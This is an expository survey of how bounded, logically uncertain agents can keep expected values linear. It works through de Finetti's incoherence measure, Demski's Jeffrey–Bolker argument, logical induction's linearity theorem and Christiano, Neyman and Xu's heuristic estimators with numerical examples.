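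A price outside the range makes the agent easier to exploit. Suppose it prices X at 0.90. The opponent buys X from the agent at that price and sells it one bet on X = 1 and two bets on X = 2 for a total of 1.20. The payouts cancel and the agent loses 0.30. The most it could lose on the two sides of the trade separately is 1.10 + 1.20 = 2.30, so its rate of loss is 0.30/2.30, or about 13%. Before it priced X, the rate was 0.1/1.1, or about 9%.

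If q is 1, the range shrinks to the single price μ, the ordinary expected value. So this rule agrees with de Finetti's theory for a coherent agent and allows a wider range of prices for an agent further from coherence.

Incoherent agents can also use Bayes' rule. Seidenfeld and colleagues show that when q is below 1, an agent can price a conditional bet by the usual ratio of its prices without raising its rate of loss. More importantly for Savage's problem, they prove that an agent can learn about a mathematical constant from random data even if its starting credences are incoherent, so the statistician no longer needs the stooge. She knows that the region is the square and that its share is the constant 2/π, but she starts by treating every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely and updates by Bayes' rule as the points land. With probability 1, her credences concentrate on the true value and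 her incoherence, by the neutral measure, falls to zero.

Her first estimate of the share is 0.5, which is about 0.137 too low. After n points, the typical error is about 0.48/√n, or 0.05 after a hundred points and 0.005 after ten thousand. Similarly, the program that estimated the value of carbon sampled its climate scenarios at random to approximate a number that its own data already determined.

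This result requires a random experiment whose outcomes depend on the unknown number, and there is no obvious experiment of this kind for the 10^100th digit of pi. The agent also cannot generally calculate how incoherent it is. To do so for its price on a single digit, it would have to subtract the true digit from that price, and if it knew the digit it wouldn't need the measure.

### Expected values without complete worlds

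De Finetti's agent does not need a credence in every state, but each quantity it prices still has a value in every state. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) that an agent can judge how good things are without such states.

Demski criticises a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, an agent's beliefs are about complete physical descriptions of the universe, its preferences come from a utility function that gives each description a number for how good it is, and a computer program could calculate that number to any desired accuracy.

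The last requirement rules out some simple preferences. Suppose an agent gets 10 if it ever pushes a button and −10 if it never does. A program that reads a record of the days one at a time can return 10 when it finds a push. If there is no push, it reads forever, because no finite number of days without a push rules out a later one.

Demski's alternative comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. In their theory, an agent assigns a value U and a probability P directly to events, such as "it rains", which can leave almost everything about the world unspecified. If A is any further event, the value of E must satisfy

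U(E) = [U(E and A)·P(E and A) + U(E and not A)·P(E and not A)] / P(E).

The street vendor's umbrellas earn 100 in rain, 40 under cloud and 10 in sun, with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The expected value of a day without sun is (20 + 12)/0.5 = 64. But the vendor may judge from experience that such a day is worth 64, without thinking about rain and cloud separately. The value of selling umbrellas is then 0.5 × 64 + 0.5 × 10 = 37, as before. If the vendor later splits the sunless days into rain and cloud, the formula requires the new values, weighted by probability, to average to 64.

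Jeffrey–Bolker theory does not relax linearity. Its central theorem, as Konek states it, is that an agent whose preferences satisfy the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms ranks events by a ratio M/P, where P is a probability and M is an additive quantity that can be negative. In the vendor's case, M is value times probability, which gives 20 for rain, 12 for cloud and 5 for sun, for a total of 37. Demski calls his position conservative.

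The theory also treats direct comparison differently from de Finetti's. The agent can prefer one of the events "the vendor sells umbrellas" and "the vendor sells ice cream" to the other, but "umbrellas minus ice cream" is not an event, so the agent has no separate value for it that could contradict its values for the two events.

Taking expected values as basic lets the agent judge events whose utility it could not compute from complete worlds. In Demski's button example, the agent gives probability 1/4 to pushing on the first day, 1/8 to the second, and half as much to each later day, with probability 1/2 left for never pushing. It treats "I push the button at some point" as a single event with initial probability 1/2, so it values its prospects at 0. After n days without a push, the probability falls to 1/(1 + 2^n), and the value is 20/(1 + 2^n) − 10. That is −3.3 after one day and −7.8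 after three. Pushing immediately is worth 10, so the agent pushes, and it never has to inspect an infinite future to decide this.

One commenter on the post gave a more everyday defence of judging without a utility function. Someone who sees a $100 bill on the ground can decide to pick it up without working out how to spend it. Demski replied that a system such as the Go program AlphaGo learns its rough valuations from feedback, and that this feedback requires computing the actual utility at some point, for example when a game ends.

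### The critical review

A reviewer agreed with Demski that an agent's preferences should not depend on its having the right physics, since someone who cares about human welfare should not have to redefine it whenever physicists revise their theories. But the reviewer thought the Jeffrey–Bolker theory offers only a hint of a solution. A full account would specify the language the agent uses to describe events and how it revises their values after observations, and would include a proof that the resulting agent behaves well. The reviewer added that another theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, handles changing physics while keeping a utility function, though it replaces ordinary expectations with a different kind.

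The reviewer's strongest argument is that the probability of the button ever being pushed can be uncomputable. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random, and the button is pushed on day n exactly when the program stops after n steps. Anyone can simulate this day by day. But the probability that the button is ever pushed is the probability that a random program eventually stops. This number is known as Chaitin's constant, and no program can compute it to arbitrary accuracy. Treating "the button is pushed at some point" as one event does not help, because the agent still needs a probability for it. The reviewer asked how often an uncomputable utility function would have expectations that are all computable, and saw little reason to want such utility functions.

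Demski answered in the comments that he wanted to cover every preference that is rational in the sense of not being exploitable, because he did not want to exclude preferences that people really have. In reply to a more favourable review, he conceded that his post had set up a "false dichotomy" by combining three separate points. These were that an agent can have beliefs about events without complete worlds, that it can assign values to events in the same way, and that uncomputable utility functions look less strange once the values of events are basic. The random program counts against using the third point as a general solution, but it does not refute the first two.

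A bounded agent could also respond to the random program with an estimate. By running more programs for longer, it can find lower bounds that approach Chaitin's constant, but it can't know in general how close they are. Its estimates will be wrong, and those it holds at any given time will probably conflict, so it needs a standard less strict than the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms.

### Which relations to respect, and when

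The prime-counting example shows what such a standard has to address. Once the agent notices that Z equals X−Y, it has to change its prices to avoid a sure loss, but coherence does not determine which price to change. The agent has to go back to the arguments behind its prices to find the mistake. De Finetti's theory also does not specify when the agent should discover relations like this one, because the theory assumes that the agent respects all of them from the start.

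Demski suggests letting the agent revise its expectations however it likes, as long as they are not too easy to exploit. He has in mind logical induction, in which simulated traders look for profitable inconsistencies over time. He accepts that this does not guarantee good behaviour in harder versions of the button problem, where waiting has some real benefit. An agent there could keep believing that it will eventually push the button, yet never push it.

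## Logical induction and linearity in the limit

De Finetti's agent must avoid every sure loss, including those that nobody could find. In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a weaker standard, the logical induction criterion. An agent meets it if no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited money from the agent's prices at limited risk. Such an agent can still have additivity gaps, but for a large class of quantities the gaps shrink towards zero as it keeps thinking.

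### A market in mathematical sentences

A logical inductor is an agent that puts a price between $0 and $1 on every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. It can change its prices every day. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the agent has to buy and sell shares at its own prices.

A separate process proves theorems and publishes a finite list of them each day. On day n it might publish every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. The agent sees these theorems, but it also has to price all the sentences the process has not reached.

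A trader is a strategy that uses the prices so far, including today's, to decide what to buy and sell. It is efficiently computable if a program can write out the strategy for day n in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a condensed account of the theory, notes that this particular definition of efficiency is not crucial.

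Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's shares before anyone knows which sentences are true by considering every assignment of true or false to the sentences that is consistent with the published theorems and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Many of these assignments are impossible, but the agent cannot yet rule them out. A trader exploits the agent if the trader's net worth, across all these assignments and all days, is bounded below but not above. The criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the agent.

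Suppose an agent prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process publishes the theorem on day 10, the trader has spent $5 on shares that are now worth $10. The trader gains another 50 cents every day after that, so the agent fails the logical induction criterion.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. If it buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten shares of ψ at 30 cents, it spends $5. Once the process publishes "φ or ψ", the twenty shares together are worth at least $10 in every remaining state, even if the axioms decide neither φ nor ψ.

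Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet the criterion for any theorem-proving process. Each day, their program adds one more trader from a list of all efficiently computable traders. It gives each trader a limited budget and combines their orders. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader would gain almost nothing, whichever sentences turn out to be true. Such prices exist because the traders' orders must change continuously as prices change, so a trader that buys at a low price and sells at a high one must do neither at some price in between.

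*Math for AI safety* suggests that a program deciding whether to cooperate with another could assign a probability to the sentence "the other program cooperates" and revise that probability as it continues to search for a proof.

### Expectations from prices

A logically uncertain variable is a formula that provably defines exactly one number, whose value the agent may not know. For example, "ν² = 9 and ν > 0" defines 3, and a formula can define the output of a program that would take centuries to run. Two different formulas can define the same number without the agent noticing, as with the prime-counting agent's X−Y and Z.

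Garrabrant and colleagues restrict the theory to variables whose values provably lie between 0 and 1, since any other bounded quantity can be rescaled. For such a variable X, the expectation at resolution k is

E_k(X) = Σ (1/k) · P("X exceeds i/k"), summed over i = 0, 1, …, k−1,

where P is the agent's price. Suppose k is 4 and the prices for X exceeding 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 are 1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The expectation is then 2.6/4 = 0.65.

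An agent with incoherent credences can also use this threshold sum. Garrabrant and colleagues considered instead adding up values multiplied by the prices of the intervals that contain them. But an agent that has not realised that X has only one value might price the intervals from 1/2 to 3/4 and from 3/4 to 1 at 90 cents each. The sum would then be at least 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 1.125, although X cannot exceed 1. The threshold sum is an average of prices, so it always lies between 0 and 1.

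The resolution introduces a small rounding error. If the agent is certain that X is 0.6, it gives price 1 to the thresholds 0, 1/4 and 1/2, and price 0 to 3/4, so its expectation is 0.75. The formula rounds any known value up to the next multiple of 1/k. On day n, Garrabrant and colleagues set k equal to n, a choice they call fairly arbitrary, and write the result as E_n(X). The rounding error is therefore less than 0.01 from day 100 onwards.

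### Convergence and linearity

"Logical Induction" proves, in its first theorem about expectations, that E_n(X) converges as n increases for every logically uncertain variable X with values between 0 and 1. The limiting prices form a probability distribution over the states consistent with the axioms, so the limiting expectation is an ordinary expected value and is exactly linear.

Linearity in the limit would not be very useful on its own. If X is the output of a program that eventually stops, its limiting expectation is its true value. An agent could therefore have very large additivity gaps until it finished running the program and still be linear in the limit.

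The linearity theorem is stronger because it concerns a new set of quantities each day. It has three conditions:

- (a_n) and (b_n) are bounded sequences of rational numbers, which may depend on the market's prices through the same kind of efficiently computable, continuous formulas that traders use.
- (X_n), (Y_n) and (Z_n) are efficiently computable sequences of logically uncertain variables with values between 0 and 1.
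- For every n, the axioms prove that Z_n = a_n·X_n + b_n·Y_n.

Then a_n·E_n(X_n) + b_n·E_n(Y_n) − E_n(Z_n) tends to zero as n increases.

"Efficiently computable" here means that a program can quickly write down the formulas, though calculating the numbers they define may take vastly longer. The agent doesn't need to have found the proof that relates Z_n to X_n and Y_n. The theorem concerns the agent's expectations on day n, even though the process might not publish that proof until day 2^n.

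The difference between two options can be negative, so it has to be rescaled to fit the theorem. Let D_n be (X_n − Y_n + 1)/2, which lies between 0 and 1, and take 2E_n(D_n) − 1 as the agent's estimate of X_n − Y_n. Writing ≈ when the difference between two sides tends to zero, we have

1. E_n(D_n) ≈ ½E_n(X_n) + ½E_n(1 − Y_n), because D_n is the average of X_n and 1 − Y_n.
2. E_n(1 − Y_n) ≈ 1 − E_n(Y_n), because Y_n and 1 − Y_n add up to the constant 1.
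3. 2E_n(D_n) − 1 ≈ E_n(X_n) − E_n(Y_n), by substituting the second line into the first.

So the additivity gap tends to zero, even though the agent estimates the difference separately instead of subtracting one estimate from the other. D_n has its own formula, and the agent assigns separate probabilities to the sentences "D_n exceeds i/n".

### How a trader profits from a gap

Suppose Z is provably (X+Y)/2, and that on day 100 the agent's expectations are 0.60 for X, 0.40 for Y and 0.55 for Z. The average for X and Y is 0.50, so Z is overpriced by 0.05.

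For each of the hundred thresholds i/100, a trader sells 1/100 of a share in "Z exceeds i/100" and buys 1/200 of a share in each of "X exceeds i/100" and "Y exceeds i/100". The table shows, in dollars, what the trader receives and pays if X turns out to be 0.305 and Y 0.600, so that Z is 0.4525.

| Trade | Cash on day 100 | Value of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sell Z | +0.55 | −0.46 |
| Buy half of X | −0.30 | +0.155 |
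| Buy half of Y | −0.20 | +0.30 |
| Total | +0.05 | −0.005 |

The trader gains 0.045. It loses half a cent in the last column because the thresholds round X up to 0.31 and Z up to 0.46.

The same trades are profitable whatever X and Y are. Rounding up never lowers a value, so the shares in X and Y pay at least (X+Y)/2, which is Z. The trader owes Z rounded up, which is less than Z + 0.01. Rounding therefore costs the trader less than 1/k = 0.01, leaving more than 0.04 of the original 0.05. If Z is too cheap, the trader reverses every trade, and rounding again costs less than 0.01.

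The trader needs to know only how the three quantities are related. It can have no idea what X or Y is worth.

However, the trader's profit is not yet secure on day 100. Until the published theorems rule it out, there is a state in which Z exceeds every threshold and X and Y exceed none. In that state the trader owes $1 and has only the 5 cents it started with, so its net worth is −$0.95. It can limit its risk by holding one such set of trades at a time and looking for another gap only after the published theorems guarantee the profit.

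If gaps of 0.05 or more occurred on infinitely many days, this trader would complete infinitely many rounds and make more than 4 cents on each, without ever risking more than about a dollar. The criterion rules this out, so gaps of that size can occur on only finitely many days. The same argument works for any size ε > 0, because once n is above 2/ε, rounding costs the trader less than half the gap. The gap therefore tends to zero.

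A real trader cannot suddenly start trading when the gap reaches 0.05, since its orders must change continuously with prices. It can trade a little when the gap is 0.04 and trade more as the gap grows to 0.05. Garrabrant and colleagues derive linearity from a more general theorem about inequalities between quantities, without constructing this trader.

### Alice and Bob's projects in a logical inductor

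Suppose there is a new pair of carbon projects every day, along with a new climate model that determines how much a unit of carbon is worth. The first project always reduces emissions by 10 units and the second by 9. If a unit is worth between 0 and 10, dividing the projects' values by 100 puts them between 0 and 1. An agent that repeats Alice and Bob's mistake would value the first project at 0.40 and the second at 0.54.

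The second project is provably worth 0.9 times as much as the first. A trader can buy 0.9 units of the first for 0.36, sell one unit of the second for 0.54, and keep 0.18, apart from rounding. By the linearity theorem, the expectation for the second project must approach 0.9 times the expectation for the first. If those expectations stay bounded away from zero, the agent will eventually choose the first project every day, even though it estimates each one separately, because traders have compared the two directly and their trades have affected both prices.

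This works because the projects always differ by a tenth. If they became more alike each day, the true difference could shrink faster than the gap, and the theorem would not rule out the agent choosing wrongly forever.

### What happens to the other two properties

The general theorem that implies linearity also implies versions of the other two properties that characterise expected value. If X_n is provably at most Y_n, then any amount by which E_n(X_n) exceeds E_n(Y_n) tends to zero. If X_n provably equals c_n, and a program can calculate c_n efficiently, then E_n(X_n) − c_n tends to zero.

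The condition on c_n allows a logical inductor to be uncertain about digits of pi. Let X_n be a digit of pi divided by 9, with the digit so much farther out each day that no efficient method predicts it. Each X_n is a constant, but no trader can calculate it in time to profit from it. If the digits look random to every efficient strategy, the inductor's expectation of X_n on day n tends to 0.5, which corresponds to a digit of 4.5. Its expectation of each X_n settles on the true value only later. So a logical inductor is asymptotically linear and monotone wherever a program can list the relevant relations, but it assigns constants their true values only when it can feasibly find them in time.

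The same limitation explains how the linearity theorem can be true even though no computable procedure avoids every additivity gap. The earlier proof used a program whose output depended on the agent's estimate of that output. For a daily version, let D_n now be a program that outputs 1 if the agent's price on day n for "D_n outputs 1" is below 50 cents, and 0 otherwise. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that these prices converge to 50 cents.

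D_n's output is provably 0 or provably 1, so, as in the earlier proof, the agent has a gap of about one half every day. A trader could exploit this gap if it could determine the output. The output depends on whether the price is just above or just below 50 cents, and the price is too close to 50 cents for a continuous strategy to distinguish the two cases.

Closing the gap between E[X−Y] and E[X] − E[Y] also doesn't ensure that the estimates are accurate, since all three can be wrong and still be additive. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a separate result about accuracy for cases with good feedback. It applies when an efficient rule selects days far enough apart for a program to calculate the true value of each selected quantity before the next one comes up. The agent's average error on those days then tends to zero, though individual errors can still be large.

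### No guarantee for a single decision

A logical inductor is still a logical inductor after any change to its prices on finitely many days. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of an agent that sets every price to zero on day 23. All its expectations that day are 0, including that of (X−Y+1)/2, which implies an estimate of −1 for X−Y. But E[X] − E[Y] is 0, so the additivity gap is −1. A trader can make only a finite profit that day, and the criterion forbids only unlimited profits.

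The criterion therefore gives no protection to someone who has to make one important decision on day 23, or on day one billion. We can still expect a particular program to do better, since nobody would deliberately ruin its prices, but that expectation has to come from how the program works rather than from the criterion alone.

Waiting for the gap between E[X−Y] and E[X] − E[Y] to close is an unsatisfactory remedy. The gap tends to zero over time for a fixed pair of options, but if a finite computation determines their values, the agent may have to wait until it could have run that computation and compared the results.

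The agent also cannot focus its computing on the decision at hand, because the program described by Garrabrant and colleagues has no mechanism for directing its computing towards a question that someone cares about. They list this as an open problem. They suggest that a decision-making program might use a logical inductor to identify which mathematical facts are relevant, but call the idea speculative. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) develops a theory for bounded agents that make choices, and uses it to justify playing a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

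### How long a gap can last

*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) suggests that computing the exactly linear limiting prices directly, without the market, is far out of reach. The paper shows that no formula of arithmetic can define coherent probabilities that give 1 to every truth of arithmetic, so no program can compute them either. Such a formula would also define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. The paper also considers weaker requirements, with provability in place of truth. Formulas can define some of the resulting probabilities, but programs still cannot compute them.

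A logical inductor's limiting prices also give probability 1 to every provable sentence. Its daily prices converge to these limits, but no program can calculate in general how long convergence will take. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this for the prices of theorems, and their argument extends to additivity gaps.

Suppose a program could calculate, for any provable relation of the form Z = X−Y and any error ε, a day after which the gap between E[Z] and E[X] − E[Y] stays below ε. For any sentence φ, let X be the constant 1, let Y be 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false, and let Z be the constant 0.

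1. If φ is a theorem, then Z provably equals X−Y, so the gap must stay below ε after the calculated day.
2. If φ is not a theorem, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that its limiting price is below $1. The agent's expectation for Y then stays below 1 in the limit, and for a small enough ε there will be a gap larger than ε after the calculated day.
3. A second program could therefore search for a proof of φ and, at the same time, for a gap that occurs too late. One of the two searches would always succeed, and the program would find out whether φ is a theorem.

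No program can do this for every sentence, as Church and Turing showed, so the first program cannot exist either.

This rules out a single computable bound on how long gaps last across all provable relations, though some gaps may still close quickly. A useful bound might exist for a restricted class of relations, such as sums of a few program outputs. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) identifies this as an area for progress, because the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation an agent will need for a given task.

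The known program is also far too slow to use. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to Solomonoff's theory of prediction, an uncomputable ideal that resembles practical methods for combining many predictors. They propose choosing a limited subject and a collection of very fast traders, and testing how well approximately stable prices satisfy logical relations in practice. Fewer of the theorems would hold for an agent built this way, because the excluded traders could not correct its prices.

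### Arguments without a track record

Suppose someone finds a new kind of argument that X is worth more than Y. A logical inductor cannot evaluate the argument directly. If the argument is a proof, the theorem-proving process will eventually output its conclusion. If it is a good argument but not a proof, like the reasoning behind the rule of thumb for primes, it can affect prices only through a trader that bets on it.

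In Garrabrant and colleagues' program, such a trader may begin with very little influence. The program multiplies a trader's orders by 2^(−j−b), where j is the trader's position on the program's list and b is the trader's budget in dollars. A trader in position 40 with a budget of $1 starts with a weight of 2^(−41), less than a trillionth. If it doubled its money on every bet, it would need 41 bets to control one dollar.

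Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu object to this dependence on past success. They study heuristic estimators because they want a method that can recognise a good argument before it has a track record.

Garrabrant and colleagues offer an analogy that makes the market's approach look more reasonable. In their account, G. H. Hardy came to trust the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan's later unproved claims after verifying enough of the earlier ones. A logical inductor can similarly come to rely on a method whose results it cannot yet check. This approach is sensible for a stream of similar claims from one source, but a mathematician can also read a single unfamiliar argument, see why it makes the conclusion likely, and change an estimate the same day.

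## Heuristic estimators that are required to be linear

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes a heuristic estimator as a program that takes a formal description of a number and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess. Like a proof checker, it relies on someone else to find the arguments, but it always gives a guess and revises it as arguments arrive, whereas a proof checker gives no verdict until it has a complete proof.

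G(X | Π) denotes the estimate of X given a set of arguments Π. Christiano and his co-authors want these estimates to be exactly linear from the start, not just in the limit.

### A default guess for products

Linearity determines the estimate of X + Y from the estimates of X and Y. It doesn't determine the estimate of XY, because E[XY] also depends on how X and Y are related. Under the presumption of independence, an agent estimates E[XY] as E[X]·E[Y] until it finds an argument that X and Y are related.

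*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) illustrates this with prime numbers. About 1% of the whole numbers between e^100 and e^101 are prime. If k is a random number in this range, the presumption of independence gives a chance of 1% × 1% = 0.01% that k and k+2 are both prime. The first correction is that if k is prime it is odd, so k+2 is odd too and twice as likely to be prime. That raises the estimate to 0.02%. A prime k is also not divisible by 3, which raises the chance that k+2 is divisible by 3 from one third to one half and lowers the estimate to 0.015%. Similar corrections for 5, 7 and so on bring it to about 0.013%.

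The first guess can also be wrong. The same presumption gives a 0.01% chance for k and k+1, but the true chance is zero because one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

Even an estimate of 0 or 1 can be revised, whereas conditioning an ordinary probability distribution on new evidence never changes a probability of 0 or 1. If cubes and sums of two cubes were unrelated, then a³ + b³ = c³ would have a solution in positive whole numbers with probability 1. But every large solution would have to come from a smaller one by a fixed formula, and there are no small ones, so the probability drops from 1 to 0.

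### Six properties

Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have:

- It gives constants their own value: G(c | Π) = c.
- It is linear: G(aX + bY | Π) = a·G(X | Π) + b·G(Y | Π).
- It respects proofs: anyone with a proof that X ≥ 0 can turn it into an argument π such that G(X | Π) ≥ 0 for every Π that contains π.
- It ignores irrelevant arguments: adding an argument with no bearing on X leaves G(X | Π) unchanged.
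- It ignores the order of the arguments and any repetition among them.
- It presumes independence: if Π gives no reason to think that X and Y are related, then G(XY | Π) = G(X | Π)·G(Y | Π).

The properties about irrelevance and independence are informal, because nobody has said precisely when an argument is irrelevant or when it relates two quantities. In 2022, Christiano and his co-authors knew of no estimator with all six properties.

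Ordinary expectation is linear, monotone and correct about constants. A heuristic estimator keeps linearity but weakens the other two properties. It has to get a constant right only when the constant is written out as a number, so G(2 | Π) must be 2, but G(2·2 | Π) need not be 4, and the estimate for a distant digit of pi can be 4.5. It has to be monotone only where someone has supplied a proof of the inequality.

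Like the prime-counting agent, a heuristic estimator can give different estimates for "Z" and "X−Y" until it receives the proof that they are equal. The proof yields two arguments, one that Z − (X−Y) is at least 0 and one that it is at most 0. By linearity, G(Z) − G(X−Y) must then satisfy the same bounds, so the two estimates must be equal, but the properties do not determine which of them should change.

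Christiano and his co-authors explain why it would be too strong to also require that an argument never make an estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the estimator has no information about them, so it estimates A+B+C at 0. A valid proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has increased the error from 1 to 2.

Someone who wants to mislead the estimator can distort the estimate much more. If a hundred such numbers sum to zero, a person who proves the values of only the fifty positive ones will raise the estimate to 50. A human reader would suspect that the arguer was hiding something, but the estimator has no information about how the arguer chose what to prove. Letting two opponents take turns does not always help, because each of one side's proofs may move the estimate further. If a third of the terms are 2 and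 the rest are −1, the side arguing for a high total raises the estimate by 2 with each proof, while the other side lowers it by only 1.

### An estimator that is not linear

Christiano and his co-authors describe a deliberately bad estimator to show what can go wrong. It accepts proofs that a number lies between two bounds and returns the midpoint of the tightest bounds it has.

Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything else about them. The products AB, A(1−B), (1−A)B and (1−A)(1−B) are also each 0 or 1, so the estimator assigns 1/2 to each, and the four estimates sum to 2. But exactly one of the products is 1, so their sum is always 1.

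The same example contains an additivity gap of 1/2. The estimator assigns 1/2 to A(1−B), which equals A − AB, but it also assigns 1/2 to both A and AB, so subtracting their separate estimates gives 0.

The presumption of independence fixes this. The estimate for AB becomes 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and by linearity the estimate for A(1−B) is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. The estimates for the other two products are also 1/4, so the four estimates sum to 1.

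### A circuit with three inputs

Christiano and his co-authors suggest Boolean circuits as a simple test case for estimators. A Boolean circuit combines input bits using gates such as AND, OR and XOR, where XOR outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The task is to estimate the probability that the circuit outputs 1 when every input is a fair coin toss.

One of their examples has three inputs. A circuit that behaves as they describe is L XOR R, where

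- L = (z₁ OR z₂) AND (z₁ XOR z₃),
- R = (z₂ OR z₃) AND (z₁ XOR z₃).

The simplest method is to treat each gate's inputs as independent. Each OR gate then outputs 1 with probability 3/4, and the XOR gate inside the brackets does so with probability 1/2, so L and R are each 1 with probability 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8. The final XOR outputs 1 when L and R differ, which has probability 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64, or about 47%.

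The true answer is 2/8. L and R are both 0 whenever z₁ equals z₃, which leaves four inputs to check.

| z₁, z₂, z₃ | L | R | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

L and R are each 1 in three of the eight cases, so the presumption caused no error up to that point. The error comes when the method combines them. By linearity, the probability of L XOR R is exactly P(L) + P(R) − 2·P(L and R). The method estimates P(L and R) as 3/8 × 3/8 = 9/64, but L and R share an input and are both 1 in two of the eight cases, or 16/64. Adding an argument that includes this correction lowers the estimate from 48/64 − 18/64 = 30/64 to 48/64 − 32/64 = 16/64, which is correct.

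Running the circuit on random inputs would also give a good estimate, more easily. The case for arguments is strongest when the probability is tiny. Distinguishing a probability of 2^−256 from one of 2^−512 would take about 2^256 random inputs, while an argument about the circuit's structure might do it quickly. An argument can also explain the answer. Neyman gives the example of a circuit that takes three numbers, a, b and c, and checks whether the larger of a and b equals the larger of b and c. Usually this happens because b is the largest of the three, but occasionally it happens because a equals c, and counting outputs would not separate the two cases. The research is aimed mainly at neural networks, in the hope that such arguments could reveal rare failures that testing would miss.

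### Cumulant propagation

The best general method Christiano and his co-authors had in 2022 was cumulant propagation. It works on circuits that add and multiply real numbers, where the inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. One example is the circuit (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂).

1. The crudest version tracks only means. The mean of z₁ + z₂ is 0 and the mean of 1 + z₂ is 1, so it estimates their product at 0 × 1 = 0.
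2. A better version also tracks covariances. Both factors contain z₂, so their covariance is 1. The mean of a product is the product of the means plus the covariance, which gives 0 + 1 = 1, the exact answer.
3. With three factors, even the covariances are not enough. E[XYZ] is the sum of E[X]E[Y]E[Z], each covariance multiplied by the remaining mean, and a leftover term κ(X, Y, Z). This leftover is the third cumulant, which measures the part of the relationship that involves all three quantities at once. The mean is the first cumulant, the covariance is the second, and there are higher ones for larger groups.

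Tracking every cumulant of a large circuit would take too long, so an argument is a list of the groups that deserve attention. The algorithm works through the circuit gate by gate, computing the cumulants on the list and treating all the others as zero. At an addition gate, cumulants add:

κ(x + y, S) = κ(x, S) + κ(y, S),

where S is any group of other quantities. At a multiplication gate,

κ(xy, S) = κ(x, y, S) + Σ κ(x, S₁)·κ(y, S₂),

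summed over all the ways of splitting S into two groups S₁ and S₂, either of which may be empty. If S itself is empty, this is the rule for the mean of a product from step 2.

Treating a missing cumulant as zero generalises the presumption of independence. Christiano and colleagues report that this method has all of their desired properties except respect for proofs. That failure is serious because the method can estimate the square of a real number as negative. On a Boolean circuit, with AND written as multiplication and NOT x as 1−x, it can give a probability below 0 or above 1.

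A small case shows how. Let A, B and C be three bits inside a circuit, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The arguments establish that A and B differ 5% of the time and that B and C differ 5% of the time. Nobody has mentioned A and C, so the method treats them as independent and expects them to differ 50% of the time. Now ask how often B is the odd one out, with A and C agreeing against it. Write [A≠B] for the quantity that is 1 if A and B differ and 0 otherwise. In every case,

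[A≠B] + [B≠C] = [A≠C] + 2·[B is the odd one out].

Taking estimates of both sides gives 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.5 + 2q, where q is the estimated probability that B is the odd one out, so q = −0.2.

The four estimates satisfy additivity exactly, and the negative number arises because they do. The street vendor's valuations, with weights of 0.7, 0.7 and −0.4, were likewise linear but not monotone.

Replacing −0.2 with 0 breaks linearity, since the left side of the equation is still 0.1 and the right side becomes 0.5. It also discards any information about q in the arguments. It is better to revise the bad guess. If B's disagreements with A are independent of its disagreements with C, then A and C differ 9.5% of the time, and q is (0.1 − 0.095)/2 = 0.0025, or 5% of 5%.

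Christiano and his co-authors recommend this kind of guess for missing covariances and can compute it reasonably fast. The guess comes from choosing the distribution with *maximum entropy*, the one that assumes least beyond what the arguments establish. They had no comparable method for higher cumulants. If X has mean 0, variance 1 and a fourth cumulant of 100, and the method treats the third, fifth and sixth cumulants as zero, it estimates (100X − X³)², which cannot be negative, at about −9,085. (The paper gives −8,485 because it uses 100 for the mean of X⁴ where its own formula gives 103.) The method can't use a maximum-entropy distribution here because none exists.

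### Neyman's algorithm

Neyman started by requiring linearity and respect for proofs, then looked for a fast algorithm with both properties. He found one for Boolean circuits.

Let p(C) be the fraction of inputs on which circuit C outputs 1, and let C[x=0] be the circuit with input x fixed at 0. Half of all inputs have x = 0, so p(C) is the average of p(C[x=0]) and p(C[x=1]). Neyman's linearity condition is that the estimates obey the same rule:

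G(C | Π) = ½·G(C[x=0] | Π) + ½·G(C[x=1] | Π).

His version of respect for proofs covers linear inequalities between the probabilities of different circuits. It leaves out statements such as "p(C) is either below 1/3 or above 2/3", because someone who has proved only this could still sensibly estimate p(C) at 1/2.

The algorithm has four steps.

1. Check every proof in Π and write down the inequalities they establish.
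2. Add the equations that must hold among versions of the same circuit with different inputs fixed.
3. Use linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, to find estimates that satisfy everything on the list.
4. For each circuit, build a simple formula that assigns a number to every individual input and has the averages found in step 3. To estimate a version of the circuit with some inputs fixed, average the formula over the inputs that remain.

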